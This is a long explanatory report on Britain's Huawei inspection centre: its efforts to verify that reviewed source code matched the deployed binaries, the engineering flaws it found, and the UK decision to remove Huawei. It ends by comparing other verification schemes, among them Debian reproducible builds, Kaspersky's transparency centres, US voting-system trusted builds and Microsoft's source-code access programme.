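Huawei built its software on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Engineers can start every build from a fresh, identical copy of a virtual machine, but many of Huawei's already contained the results of earlier builds, other debris, and source code that was sometimes unrelated to the product. A build on such a machine may use an old file instead of the current one, so the result depends on earlier builds. Inspectors who start with a clean machine may then get a different binary, or the build may fail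 because it needs one of the leftover files.

The tools caused further differences. Engineers had installed some of them several times on the same machine, or on machines that did not need them, and many were so old that their makers no longer supported them. Some were non-deterministic, meaning they could produce different bytes from the same source code each time they ran. This can happen, for example, when a tool processes several files at once and adds them to the binary in the order it finishes them. Other tools optimised programs differently depending on settings stored on the machine, outside the source code. Two engineers with the same code and tools could therefore produce different binaries without either making a mistake. The centre could not easily recreate many of these environments.

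The faults in the source code were worse for an inspector, because they affected what the centre was reading as well as what it could build. Products contained several copies and versions of the same component, and in some cases components that appeared to have the same version number were significantly different. If two different files are both labelled version 3.2, a record that a product contains version 3.2 does not show which file it has, and an inspector's approval of one does not cover the other. An earlier sign of this came in 2016, when the HCSEC Oversight Board observed that a small change in a product's version number did not always mean a small change in its code, and that successive versions of a product were not always related in obvious ways.

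Some new product releases contained an older version of a component than the previous release had. Any repairs Huawei had made between the two versions could disappear, so an operator that installed the update might bring back a flaw it thought it had removed.

The centre also found circular dependencies, in which two components each need the other. Engineers sometimes get round this by starting with a previously compiled copy of one component. The finished product then depends partly on an old binary, and the inspectors also have to find out where that binary came from.

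Many of these faults had an organisational cause. Huawei had been investing in configuration management since the British demand of 2010, but it had not applied the improvements to all of its development groups, or equally to code, tools and build scripts. It managed product code, the code for the underlying platforms, and components from other companies in three different ways.

The NCSC told the board in 2019 that Huawei's products had no "end-to-end integrity", and that it had limited confidence in the company's ability to understand what any given build contained. As a result, when Huawei fixed a flaw in one build, nobody could be sure it had fixed the same flaw in another, and operators worried that they were receiving different software under similar version numbers.

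Even if the defects were accidental, as the NCSC believed, a disorderly build process helps a saboteur hide changes. In the invented example above, the four suspicious bytes stand out because the inspectors can account for every other difference. If the two files had differed in thousands of places for no known reason, those four bytes would have been very hard to notice, and Huawei could have blamed them on its tools. Until Huawei fixed its ordinary engineering problems, the inspectors could not rule out tampering by its staff or by someone who had broken into its systems.

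### Was the programme worth continuing?

By March 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board doubted that there was "any utility" in continuing with binary equivalence. The pilot had shown that it was impractical on any useful scale with the existing build process. Each match took extensive manual work and applied to only one version of one product, so the inspectors would have to repeat the work for Huawei's next release. The centre and the NCSC agreed that rebuilding the process from scratch would be better. The NCSC still wanted every product in British networks to have a repeatable build, but as a routine result of good engineering.

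This was probably the right aim, though it meant relying on a much larger reform. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering, which the NCSC regarded as a budget for activities not yet specified. The NCSC's technical director thought five years was roughly the best anyone could hope for. If the centre had stopped matching individual products in the meantime, Britain might have gone until at least 2023 without knowing whether the inspectors were reading the right code for any of the equipment it depended on.

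The board also warned that a single good build would give no confidence in a product's long-term security. It wanted to see improvement across several versions and products before reconsidering its assessment. It said it could give only limited assurance about equipment already in use until the build process had fundamentally changed.

### The eight verified builds

The matching work continued and went better than the HCSEC Oversight Board had feared. During 2019 the centre wrote five reports on binary equivalence in addition to its planned evaluations. The board said in its 2020 report that the centre had verified the match for eight product builds, up from one. According to the board, this gave confidence that the centre had inspected the specific products in use in British networks, which it could not say of any product a year earlier.

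In a table of technical findings in the same report, the board described the achievement slightly differently, writing that the centre had verified that it "can check" binary equivalence for eight builds. Taken literally, this means that the check was possible, not necessarily that the builds had passed it. The statement in the main text is clearer and is probably what the board meant, but a single account of the programme's most important result would have been better.

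Eight was also a small number. The centre completed 42 product evaluations in 2019 alone, and the NCSC said it intended to verify every version that the centre had assessed and that operators were using. The board did not publish how many versions this covered, but there were many, because Huawei supplied different operators with different software for the same product. Britain's four mobile operators had five versions of the 5G base station between them. Huawei also issued large patches that changed much of a product, so a match for the original release would not show what was running after a patch of this kind.

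The NCSC's main objection was that binary equivalence remained a "bespoke project" and was not something the build process consistently produced. Huawei had simplified and greatly improved the builds for certain products used in Britain, but the NCSC saw no evidence that the company's methods had changed generally and had no confidence that the matches would continue. Engineers can spend months making one release match, then return to their old habits for the next. In a special project, the supplier also knows in advance which builds will be inspected and can take more care over those than over the rest.

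Huawei's position had some merit, since the board had no authority over the company's worldwide engineering and Britain needed to know only about the products in its own networks. If Huawei had kept preparing a matching build for each of those products, a project for one country could have met Britain's needs. But Britain would have depended on Huawei's willingness to keep doing the extra work, and the company had already missed earlier targets. In December 2016 it had promised binary equivalence for all products, and in 2018 the board expected to have it by the middle of 2020. Huawei now committed to providing it for officially released versions of all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020.

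### The figure for 2020

The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in June 2021 that during 2020 Huawei had provided products that met the NCSC's standard for eight product builds, in line with expectations. The board's 2020 report had also given the number as eight, but neither report named the products, so the two reports do not show whether these were the same builds.

If these were the same builds as before, the total had not risen in a year. If they were new releases of the same products, Huawei had repeated its success, which would partly answer the NCSC's worry that the matches would not last. If they were builds of different products, the centre might have had as many as sixteen matched builds by the end of 2020. The phrase "during 2020" and the board's description of "progress" suggest new builds. But the board did not say that the total had grown, and one might expect it to have said so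 if the total had doubled.

The board's wording had also changed. For 2019 it said that the centre had verified the match, but for 2020 it said that Huawei had provided products that met the standard. For 2020 the centre produced 24 product evaluations, five evaluations of operators' networks and one report on software quality but, unlike the previous year, no separate reports on binary equivalence. The staff may have checked binary equivalence as part of the product evaluations, but there is less published evidence of independent verification for 2020 than for 2019.

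The 2021 report also cannot show whether Huawei kept its promise to cover all the products it sold in Britain, because the promise took effect in December 2020, the last month the report covers. The board only repeated the promise.

The board's discussion of binary equivalence for 2020 does not repeat the criticism of the bespoke project, but this is not good evidence that Huawei had met the objection. The board counted binary equivalence among the "point-issues" on which Huawei had made sustained progress, but it found no overall improvement in the quality of the company's software and looked to new legislation to deal differently with the deeper faults. It listed configuration management, which British officials had first demanded in 2010, among the subjects it and the NCSC had raised with Huawei in previous years, not among those they discussed in 2020.

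## What did the inspections find, and what did they change?

The centre's staff reported several hundred flaws and other problems to British operators in 2018, and considerably more in 2019. Huawei fixed all the flaws they reported in 2020, but the overall quality of its software did not improve. By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. It did this because new American sanctions would make Huawei's future products harder to check, not because the centre had struggled to match source code to binaries.

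### The flaws

The centre completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, 39 in 2018 and 42 in 2019. In 2020, when lockdowns limited how many people could be in the building, it completed 24. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and the centre met this target in 2018 and 2019. Each year it also carried out three to five larger evaluations of how an operator had combined Huawei's products in its network.

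The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in 2019 that the several hundred "vulnerabilities and issues" found the previous year were roughly what it expected, given the larger number of evaluations. It gave no exact figure and did not separate exploitable flaws from lesser problems. The number rose again in 2019, which the NCSC attributed to the centre's better tools and a few very badly written components. The totals are therefore a poor guide to whether Huawei's software was getting better or worse, because better inspectors find more flaws in the same code.

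Many of the flaws were serious and elementary. Some equipment had default passwords, which an attacker can look up. An attacker could crash some of it by sending a malformed message. Elsewhere, a message from outside could overflow the memory set aside for it, which can let an attacker run their own instructions. The NCSC warned that someone who knew of these flaws and could reach the equipment might read customers' traffic, reconfigure parts of the network or stop it working. Most British operators had designed their networks so that outsiders could reach very little of the equipment directly. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2020 that, to the best of the NCSC's knowledge, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain.

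### Two versions of a base station

In June 2018 the board met at Huawei's premises in Shanghai, and the NCSC used the visit to look at the company's live development systems. Huawei presented its process for managing software components and some evidence that its engineers followed it. The NCSC then had the development database searched for a component of its own choosing, OpenSSL, a free and widely used library of code for encrypting communications. The search showed, as the prepared presentation had not, that Huawei permitted an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions in its products, including unsupported versions with known vulnerabilities.

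The board also asked the centre to compare two major versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the equipment that exchanges radio signals with mobile phones. Huawei had expected its engineering improvements to be in general use by the time it finished the later version, so the comparison was a reasonable test of whether they had worked.

For OpenSSL, the improvement was large but incomplete:

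| OpenSSL code in the product | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, of 4 releases | 6, of 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, of 14 releases | 17, of 3 releases |
| Smaller fragments | From 10 releases | From the same 10 releases |

Duplicates matter because OpenSSL handles data from the network and its maintainers regularly publish fixes. An engineer applying a fix has to find every copy, including fragments that colleagues pasted into other files and then changed. Huawei's engineers had evidently missed some, because the later version still appeared to contain 10 publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. An attacker would not have needed to discover a new one. The board gave no equivalent figure for the earlier version, so it is impossible to say how much safer the clean-up made the product.

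The centre found other improvements, including much less duplicated code overall. But programmers were still widely ignoring a secure coding standard that Huawei had made compulsory in 2013. They had also switched off warnings from tools that search source code for likely mistakes, where the centre thought the warnings should have stayed on.

### Safe names for unsafe functions

Some of the source code was misleading. In the programming language C, the function `memcpy` copies a given number of bytes from one place in memory to another without checking that they fit. If a program has set aside 16 bytes for a name and copies 40 bytes there, the last 24 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Safer versions also take the size of the destination and return an error if the data is too big for it.

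Huawei's rules required the safer versions. However, the centre found lines such as this one in the base station's source code:

```
#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)
```

A `#define` line makes the compiler replace one piece of text with another before compiling the code. Suppose that elsewhere in the product a programmer writes `SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(name, 16, message, 40)`. An inspector would see what looks like a safe function with the correct limit of 16 bytes, and would expect it to reject the 40-byte message. But the compiler replaces the call with `memcpy(name, message, 40)`, which has no such limit, so the program copies all 40 bytes.

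Other definitions kept the safe function but made its check useless. They used the amount of data to be copied as the size of the destination, so the function would compare 40 with 40 and allow the copy even if the message didn't fit.

The board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". A less damning possibility is that programmers who had been ordered to remove `memcpy` from a great deal of old code took the quickest way to get rid of the name. Either way, reading the code became much less reliable. Verifying that the source matched the binary would not have helped, because the misleading line was part of the genuine source code.

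The centre got round the problem by counting function calls in the binary, where the substitutions had already taken place. It chose a circuit board in the base station that handles messages from untrusted sources, where programmers should have been especially careful:

| Kind of function | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying memory (like `memcpy`) | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
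| Copying text (like `strcpy`) | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| Assembling text (like `sprintf`) | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

These figures include only direct calls, so the true number of unsafe calls may be higher. An unsafe call is not always exploitable, since the programmer may have checked the size of the data beforehand. But the centre found that programmers often used the safe functions incorrectly, so calls in the safe column are not necessarily safe. Because the counts describe the binary itself, they would stand even if Huawei had sent the wrong source code.

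### The broadband flaws of 2019

The worst flaws that the HCSEC Oversight Board described publicly were in fixed-access products, which connect homes and businesses to the broadband network. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in the code that handles messages from users' equipment. The code was particularly poor, and the products ran on an old operating system without modern defences. Operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks.

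The NCSC told Huawei to repair the flaws, rewrite the affected code and redesign the product's security. Huawei delivered the repair on time, but while making it, its engineers added a command that could switch off the product's additional layers of protection. The HCSEC Oversight Board said this showed "a complete lack of security awareness". Huawei updated much of the code but did not rewrite all of it, and promised the redesign by June 2020. A year later the board reported that Huawei had repaired all of the flaws and rewritten some of the code, which the centre had then re-examined. The board did not mention the redesign.

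Also in 2019, the centre delayed giving Huawei the full details of a flaw so that Britain could protect itself first. The rules allowed this in rare cases of national significance. The board did not say how long the delay lasted. It also did not identify the flaw, so it is unclear whether it was one of the broadband vulnerabilities.

For mobile networks, the centre had to analyse all five versions of the 5G base station that the four British operators were using. Huawei said the versions came from a single product line sold worldwide, in which case British inspectors could have used other countries' analyses. The NCSC saw no evidence for this claim, so the centre had to do all the work itself.

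### What "limited assurance" meant

From 2018, the board said it could give only limited assurance that the national security risks from Huawei's role in critical networks could be sufficiently mitigated in the long term. This described officials' confidence that they could keep managing the risks, not how insecure the networks were, and it was not a criticism of the centre. It also did not imply sabotage, because the NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering, not the Chinese state.

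Even limited assurance depended on the centre. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in 2019 that it could offer this much only because British officials understood the defects in Huawei's existing equipment fairly well. As a last resort, the NCSC could use that knowledge to tell Huawei exactly what to repair, as it did once later that year. The board did not consider this sustainable. It expected products new to Britain, and major new releases of existing ones, to be harder to manage, because officials would not know their faults and could not assume that one Huawei team worked like another.

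The phrase was easy to misread as either good or bad news. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei’s overall security practices* summarised the 2020 report as concluding that all perceived risks were manageable, which is more than the board had said. ITPro's *Huawei poses ‘significantly increased risk’ to UK network operators* reported Huawei's claim that the 2019 report did not suggest British networks were more vulnerable than the year before, although the board had written of new risks to the networks. A year later, the board itself said that its limited assurance did not suggest networks were more vulnerable than they had been. Both statements can be true, because inspections can reveal flaws that were already there.

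### Huawei's promises and repairs

In September 2018 the board asked Huawei for a plan to repair a single product, and eventually chose the 4G base station. The deadline was 19 October, later extended to 26 October. Most of the document Huawei produced was a general security analysis and a description of how its processes were supposed to work. The NCSC gave Huawei another four weeks, but saw no real progress at the next meeting and wrote to the company again. Huawei accepted the criticism and made its five-year, $2 billion promise only after this letter.

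Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* was conciliatory. It mentioned a high-level plan for the transformation programme and promised to work with operators and the NCSC to carry it out. A year later, the NCSC still had not seen a credible plan or a reasonable account of how Huawei would divide the $2 billion. The 5G products were only slightly better than the 4G ones, and one product with significant vulnerabilities had already been through the programme. Huawei was only in the second year of five, so it was too early to call the programme a failure, but the NCSC had little reason to expect success.

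Huawei did better when officials gave it a specific problem to solve. Many of its circuit boards in Britain ran another company's old operating system, in which a flaw in one program could expose everything else on it. The NCSC had to point this out, and Huawei then took 18 months to start replacing the operating system in the networks. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019, and they dealt with another 35% in 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this progress remarkable during a pandemic, since engineers often had to visit the equipment.

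That left 48% of the boards. The HCSEC Oversight Board counted only 25% as still needing work, because the other 23% had reached the end of their supported life. It did not say that operators had removed those boards, so some of the apparent progress may have come from no longer counting equipment still in use.

In the same report, the board said that Huawei had effectively repaired every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020. But it found "no overall improvement" towards the engineering quality the NCSC expected, and new inspections kept revealing similar problems.

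### Why Britain decided to remove Huawei

The critical reports of 2018 and 2019 did not lead the government to exclude Huawei. In January 2020 it announced that operators could keep using high-risk suppliers under restrictions. One condition was that the NCSC had a plan for managing the risks from each supplier, and its plan for Huawei included the centre's continued work. The following month, a minister said in a written answer to Parliament that the government was still confident in the centre but recognised that it "alone cannot mitigate all the risks". By then officials had known for years that they could not reliably match the source code to the binaries, and had recently verified the match for eight builds.

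In May 2020 the United States extended its export controls to more goods made abroad with American technology, which threatened Huawei's supply of computer chips. The NCSC reviewed the consequences and concluded that it and the centre might no longer be able to provide sufficient assurance for some products. On 14 July the British government announced that operators would have to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove what they had by 2027.

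Huawei began replacing American components after the first sanctions in 2019, and the centre started to examine the modified products late that year. Its early work suggested that it would need to analyse hardware much more thoroughly to be as confident in the modified products as in the old ones. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned that this could limit how many products the centre could examine, and therefore how many Britain could use. Even limited assurance depended on detailed knowledge of existing equipment, which further changes would undermine.

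Huawei's poor engineering probably still contributed to the decision. Officials might have had more confidence in a redesigned product if the company's development had been orderly and its builds repeatable. The board listed both the engineering and the sanctions among its reasons for expecting new products to be harder to manage, although only the sanctions had changed between January and July.

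Some observers thought the technical argument was secondary. A July 2020 report listed in TelcoTitans' *All National Security Council (NSC) articles*, a trade news index, described the decision as a retreat under unrelenting American pressure. The United States had wanted Britain to exclude Huawei. But the sanctions, whatever their purpose, created a real problem for the inspectors, and the public evidence cannot show how much each consideration mattered to ministers. The Oversight Board said it had no input into the decisions.

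### The removal, and the end of public reporting

The government needed new powers to enforce its decision. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 placed security duties on all public telecommunications providers and, as the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) explains, allowed ministers to control the use of high-risk suppliers. In October 2022 the government used these powers to issue legally binding directions to 35 companies. The main deadlines were:

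| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Remove Huawei equipment from sites significant to national security | 28 January 2023 |
| Limit Huawei to 35% of the full-fibre access network | End of October 2023 |
| Remove Huawei from the core, the central part of the network | End of 2023 |
| Remove Huawei from 5G networks | End of 2027 |

The original deadlines were January 2023 for the core and July 2023 for the 35% limit. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state responsible, said in her *2022 Statement of the 5G Network Removal of Huawei Equipment* that a few operators might have caused outages for millions of customers by meeting those deadlines. The pandemic and equipment shortages had slowed the work.

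Enforcement took longer to arrange. Ministers did not publish guidelines on it until February 2025 (UK Parliament, *DVD Enforcement Guidelines*, 2025). The following month, a House of Commons committee approved an order defining "turnover", the figure used to calculate fines. The telecoms minister, Chris Bryant, told members that there had been no rules for this until then, although three of the deadlines above had passed more than a year earlier (Hansard, *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025*, 2025). An opposition spokesman, Ben Spencer, said he understood BT had missed some of them and asked whether it would be fined. Bryant declined to discuss individual companies but said he believed the country was on track for 2027.

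Bryant told Parliament in October 2024 that only two of the directions' deadlines remained, at the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. By December 2026, only the 2027 deadline was still to come. The government had also begun reviewing the wider law. Digital Policy Alert's *Government inquiry into Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 sections 1 to 13* lists a call for evidence on network providers' security duties, which ran from August to October 2026. It did not cover the powers over suppliers such as Huawei, which come later in the Act.

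Huawei may remain in Britain after its removal from 5G, because the directions limit its share of the full-fibre network instead of banning it there. The NCSC therefore expected to still need the centre. In July 2020 Oliver Dowden, then the culture secretary, told MPs that the centre would continue despite the challenges from sanctions, Verdict reported. In 2021 the board again called the centre an essential part of managing the risk, although it expected operators to submit far fewer new products.

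The public has learned little about the centre's work since then. The board's 2021 report appears to be the last one published. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeated a claim in the Telegraph that Nadine Dorries, Dowden's successor, had decided to shelve publication. City AM said work was continuing at Banbury but that it was unclear whether anyone was still writing reports. In June 2024, TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the Oversight Board had ended. The government said it had introduced "stronger departmental governance arrangements" instead.

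The centre probably still exists. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a page based on official company filings, listed the centre's holding company as active in 2026, at an address in Banbury. The company had filed full accounts for 2024 and a routine confirmation of its details in December 2025. Huawei set up the company solely to hold the centre, and would have little reason to keep the company if the centre had closed. But the filings don't show how many products the staff now examine, what they find, or whether Huawei kept its promise to provide matching builds for everything it sold in Britain.

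### Did the model work?

In 2019 and again in 2020, the NCSC said that finding so many problems was a sign that the model was working properly, and Huawei used almost the same words in its public statement. There is a good case for this view, because without the centre, British operators would have had the same flawed equipment and known much less about its flaws. The reports also helped people outside Britain. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called the 2019 report the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any national government up to then.

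If finding defects proves that inspection works, and finding none suggests that the products are good, then no result could count against the inspection model. A more useful test is whether Huawei repaired the flaws and whether its later products had fewer of them.

Huawei was repairing faults well by 2020, but it did poorly at keeping them out of later products. The centre was still finding similar faults ten years after it opened, and some serious vulnerabilities survived from one version of a product to the next. This was a problem for the whole British strategy, which assumed that the supplier's engineering was good. The centre was supposed to check competent work, but it ended up explaining to Huawei's engineers what was wrong with their build process. The board's reports contain no comparable figures for Huawei's competitors, so readers cannot tell from them how unusual Huawei's faults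 were.

The two results differed largely because of what Britain could demand. Fixing a vulnerability in a British network was a specific task, and the centre could check whether Huawei had done it. Huawei's methods of writing software were company-wide, and the board had no authority over the company. Officials lowered their level of assurance and published their reasons, but neither step forced Huawei to change how it worked.

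On balance, the centre succeeded as an inspectorate, but Britain failed to turn its findings into lasting reform. A credible threat to stop buying Huawei's equipment unless its engineering improved might have led to that reform, whereas better inspectors would have made little difference. By the time Parliament gave ministers the power to enforce such a threat, they had already decided that the equipment should be removed.

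## How have other reviews tied what was read to what was run?

Other reviewers have linked source code to the software in use either by rebuilding it and comparing the results or by making the official binary themselves. Volunteers do the rebuilding on a large scale for Debian, a free operating system, and Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, offers it to visitors. For American voting machines, an approved laboratory makes the official binary. Microsoft lets governments read its source code but does not advertise either kind of check. The four schemes divide the work like this:

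| Scheme | Who holds the source code | Who runs the build | What reviewers can compare | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky's Transparency Centres | The company | Visitors, on the company's premises | Rebuilt modules with released ones | No stated procedure |
| Debian | Anyone who wants it | Debian, then independent rebuilders | Whole packages, bit for bit | Debian can keep the package out of its next release |
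| US voting-system certification | Manufacturer, laboratory and a federal repository | The laboratory | Software on a machine with the certified copy, by hash | Officials can reinstall the certified copy |
| Microsoft's Government Security Program | The company | The company | Installed files with the company's hashes | No stated procedure |

### Rebuilding as a visitor

Like Huawei, Kaspersky faced foreign governments' fears that its home state could use its products to spy on them. In 2017 it announced that outsiders could examine its code, and it planned to open centres in Europe, Asia and the United States by 2020, according to the Associated Press' *Kaspersky Lab to open anti-virus software* (2017). Kaspersky now lists 13 centres, from Bogotá to Tokyo, but none in the United States.

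Regulators and corporate customers can ask Kaspersky to let them read the source code of every product that runs on customers' own machines. They can also ask to compile the code and check that the result corresponds to the modules the public receives. Access is read-only, and Kaspersky may refuse a request on security grounds, as Security MEA's *Kaspersky expands its network of Transparency Centers* explains.

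A sensible visitor would bring the hash of a module from its own computers, because comparing against a copy supplied at the centre would show only that two of Kaspersky's files matched. Even with its own hash, the visitor would need to check the machine and the tools, since it is compiling on Kaspersky's premises with help from Kaspersky's experts. A visitor that found 40 unexplained bytes would probably have much less time to investigate them than the permanent staff at Banbury.

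Few customers have used the centres. When Kaspersky announced three more, it reported just over 25 visits since 2018 and did not say how many of those visitors had compiled anything. The security researcher Chris Wysopal told the Associated Press in 2017 that such a review gives only a snapshot of software that keeps changing. This matters especially for antivirus products, which constantly receive new detection rules. Kaspersky opens every version of its updates to review, but a match for one version is not evidence about the next, so reviewers would have to repeat the work for each version.

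### Rebuilding as a routine

Debian's volunteers assemble their operating system from tens of thousands of packages, all with public source code. Debian's machines compile the packages, and most users install the binaries without looking at the source. The Reproducible Builds project aims to let anyone recompile a package and get the same file, bit for bit.

The work has taken more than a decade. The developers first met to discuss it at Debian's 2013 conference (Levsen, 2026, *Reproducing Debian in the real world*). In 2014 they designed a file that accompanies each package and lists the software present on the machine during the build. Keeping such a list is a form of the configuration management that British officials had asked Huawei for in 2010.

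Most differences between builds have mundane causes. Besides the dates and folder names in the earlier invented example, a tool may write the machine's name into the file, or format text according to the local language or time zone. Another common cause is the order in which files are listed. If one computer lists three files as a, b, c and another lists them as c, a, b, a tool that packs them in the order listed will produce two archives with the same contents but different hashes. Sorting the names before packing prevents this. For dates, the developers agreed on a standard setting that gives every tool a fixed date to use, usually that of the latest change to the source code.

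To find such faults, the project compiles each package twice and changes the conditions in between, for example by moving the clock forward more than a year. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds reported that 36,485 packages (95.4%) in the version of Debian then under development gave identical results on the type of processor found in most PCs. Another 1,256 (3.3%) compiled but gave different results, and most of the rest did not compile.

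The share had been higher, at 96.3%, in a copy of the project's statistics from October 2025. The number of reproducible packages rose by 200 over those months, but the number of unreproducible ones rose by 495. Reproducibility evidently needs upkeep, since any new package or tool version can introduce differences.

These figures show that two test builds match, which Huawei's developers could not achieve at first. The figures do not prove that the copy on Debian's servers came from the published source. A separate service, reproduce.debian.net, checks this by rebuilding the packages that Debian distributes, according to Reproducible Builds (2026). In 2025 Joost van Baal-Ilić announced on Debian's news service that over 95% of the upcoming release was reproducible on PCs, and that users could run a small program to look up the status of each package on their own computer.

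Since 9 May 2026, Debian's software has blocked packages that fail the reproducibility check from entering the branch that becomes the next release, according to *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026). The June figures still included more than a thousand unreproducible packages in that branch, perhaps because the rule controls what enters and does not by itself remove packages already there.

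Banbury, by contrast, had matched eight builds after a decade. Debian had public code and many volunteers, but it also worked on the tools and the build process so that a computer can test each new version without manual analysis. The NCSC wanted the same thing when it objected to binary equivalence being a "bespoke project". Debian's experience suggests this was a realistic demand for a very large body of software, though not one a supplier could meet quickly.

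### When the released source differs from the public source

Even when a rebuild matches perfectly, the source code that went into it may not be the code that people reviewed. In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund discovered that someone had planted malicious code in xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on many Linux systems. The developers kept the source code in a public repository but also published each release as a separate archive, and many distributors compiled from the archive. In two releases, the archive contained a build file that was not in the repository.

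A reviewer who read only the repository would have missed that file. A difference between the repository and the archive was not suspicious in itself, since developers often add automatically generated files to an archive to make it easier to compile. A reproducibility check would not have helped either, because compiling the same archive twice would have produced the same binary.

Reviewers can avoid this problem by hashing the files they read and making sure that the build starts from only those files.

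### Making the official copy

When the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency, certifies a voting system, a laboratory accredited by the commission reviews the manufacturer's source code and then compiles it in what the commission calls a trusted build.

The laboratory erases a computer and installs the operating system and build tools. It checks the hashes of the source files against those it recorded after the review to detect any later changes. It then compiles the code and records the hashes of the result. The EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual, Version 3.0* (2023) requires the laboratory to deposit the source code, its file signatures, the binary and a detailed description of the build environment in the commission's repository before certification. The EAC's *Testing & Certification Program Manual, Version 2.0* also made the manufacturer responsible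 for creating tools to identify the certified system.

With these tools, an election official can later hash the software on a machine and compare the result with the certified hash. The official does not need to see or understand the source code, so the manufacturer can keep it confidential. A compromised machine could display the expected hash regardless of what it was running, so it is safer to read the machine's storage from another computer.

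The laboratory does not have to produce the same binary twice. It does no harm if a tool writes the time of day into the file, because every machine should have an exact copy of the one official file. Officials can also act on a mismatch without explaining it, whereas at Banbury somebody had to account for each differing byte before anyone could say whether the difference mattered. An election official who finds the wrong hash knows that the machine does not have the certified software, whether because of an attack or an unapproved update, and can reinstall the certified copy. The commission can withdraw certification if the manufacturer is at fault.

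The procedure's independence depends more on who controls the machine than on whose building it is in. When the EAC revised its rules for laboratories, it restricted testing at manufacturers' own facilities but allowed some testing there in conjunction with a trusted build.

The main drawback is delay. Every change to the software has to go back through the procedure, although the commission has a separate process for smaller changes such as security patches. The delay is tolerable for voting machines, which sit unused for most of the year. It would have been much harder to tolerate for Huawei's equipment, which had many versions and frequent large patches. If a laboratory had fallen behind, the networks would have kept running software with known flaws.

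### Reading without building

Microsoft has let governments inspect its source code for longer than any of the other companies here. Microsoft (2003) announced its free Government Security Program, whose first members were NATO and Atlas, a Russian state-authorised body. Directions on Microsoft's *Government Access to Source Code Expanded* (2003) describes commercial motives as well, including competition from Linux, whose code anyone could read. According to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*, more than 40 countries and international organisations now take part.

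Members can browse and search the code of products such as Windows and Office through a secure website. Microsoft usually requires them to do this before they visit one of its four Transparency Centers, where they can examine the code more deeply. When the company opened a centre in Brasília, a Reuters report in Fortune, *How Microsoft Is Trying to Calm Fears About Spy ‘Back Doors’* (2016), said that visitors could not take electronics into the viewing room and worked on computers cut off from the internet. They could use software tools, but it was unclear whether these would allow the deep analysis needed to find a back door. The email and server products alone had as many as 50 million lines of code.

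In its current descriptions of the programme, Microsoft promotes reading, searching and analysing the code, and neither offers members the chance to compile it nor forbids them to. The rules may have changed. In 2003, Directions on Microsoft reported that agencies could modify Windows security features, whereas an earlier programme had let governments read the code but not compile it with their own changes. We therefore cannot say that Microsoft has always barred governments from compiling the code.

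Reading source code alone cannot establish that a program has no back doors, although Mark Estberg, who directed the programme, told Reuters in 2016 that governments can "verify for themselves" that there are none. In a post on Microsoft's security blog, Estberg acknowledged that a review leaves open whether the program on a customer's computer came from the code the reviewer saw. He proposed a "birth certificate" for each binary as the solution.

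*Hashing Source Code Files with Visual Studio to Assure File Integrity* (Lai, 2017) explained that Microsoft's compiler hashes each source file as it reads it and stores the hash in a separate record that accompanies the binary. A reviewer hashes the files it has read and compares the results with that record. If the supplier adds a line to a file after the review, the two hashes for that file will differ. Lai described a mismatch as a possible sign of a fault in the build or in the source archive, and a reason to investigate.

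This method works even if the compiler produces a different binary every time, which would have been a great advantage at Banbury. When a new version arrives, reviewers can also skip every file whose hash they already have. Estberg added that engineers could search the records of all their products for a file with a known flaw. Huawei's engineers could have used such an index to find their many copies of OpenSSL, though it would have missed edited copies.

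However, Estberg's claim that the records "definitively demonstrate" the link goes too far. The supplier makes the records, so a reviewer has to trust that nobody altered them and that they belong to the binary in question. The source hashes also leave out the build settings. In the earlier invented example, a leftover setting made a product accept any password, but the source files and their hashes would have been the same without it.

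Through Microsoft's *Information Sharing and Exchange*, governments in the programme receive SHA-256 hashes of the files in Microsoft's products, updated every three hours. A government can use these to confirm that a file on its computers is one that Microsoft released, but not that the file was built from the source code in the viewing room. The compiler's records might make that possible, but Microsoft's descriptions of the programme do not mention giving them to members.

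### Who checks the compiler?

All of these schemes rely on third-party build tools. VotingWorks, which makes voting systems, verifies every outside tool in its build against a known hash, checksum or digital signature, according to its *Hash/Checksum Verification of Dependencies*. This catches a tool that someone has altered on the way to the company, but not one that was already compromised when its publisher released it.

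Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how a program can contain malicious code that doesn't appear in its source code in "Reflections on Trusting Trust", his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an existing compiler to compile each new version. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password for the attacker. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could see this alteration, so the attacker adds a second one, which recognises the compiler's own source code and puts both alterations into any new compiler made from it. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes both alterations from the source.

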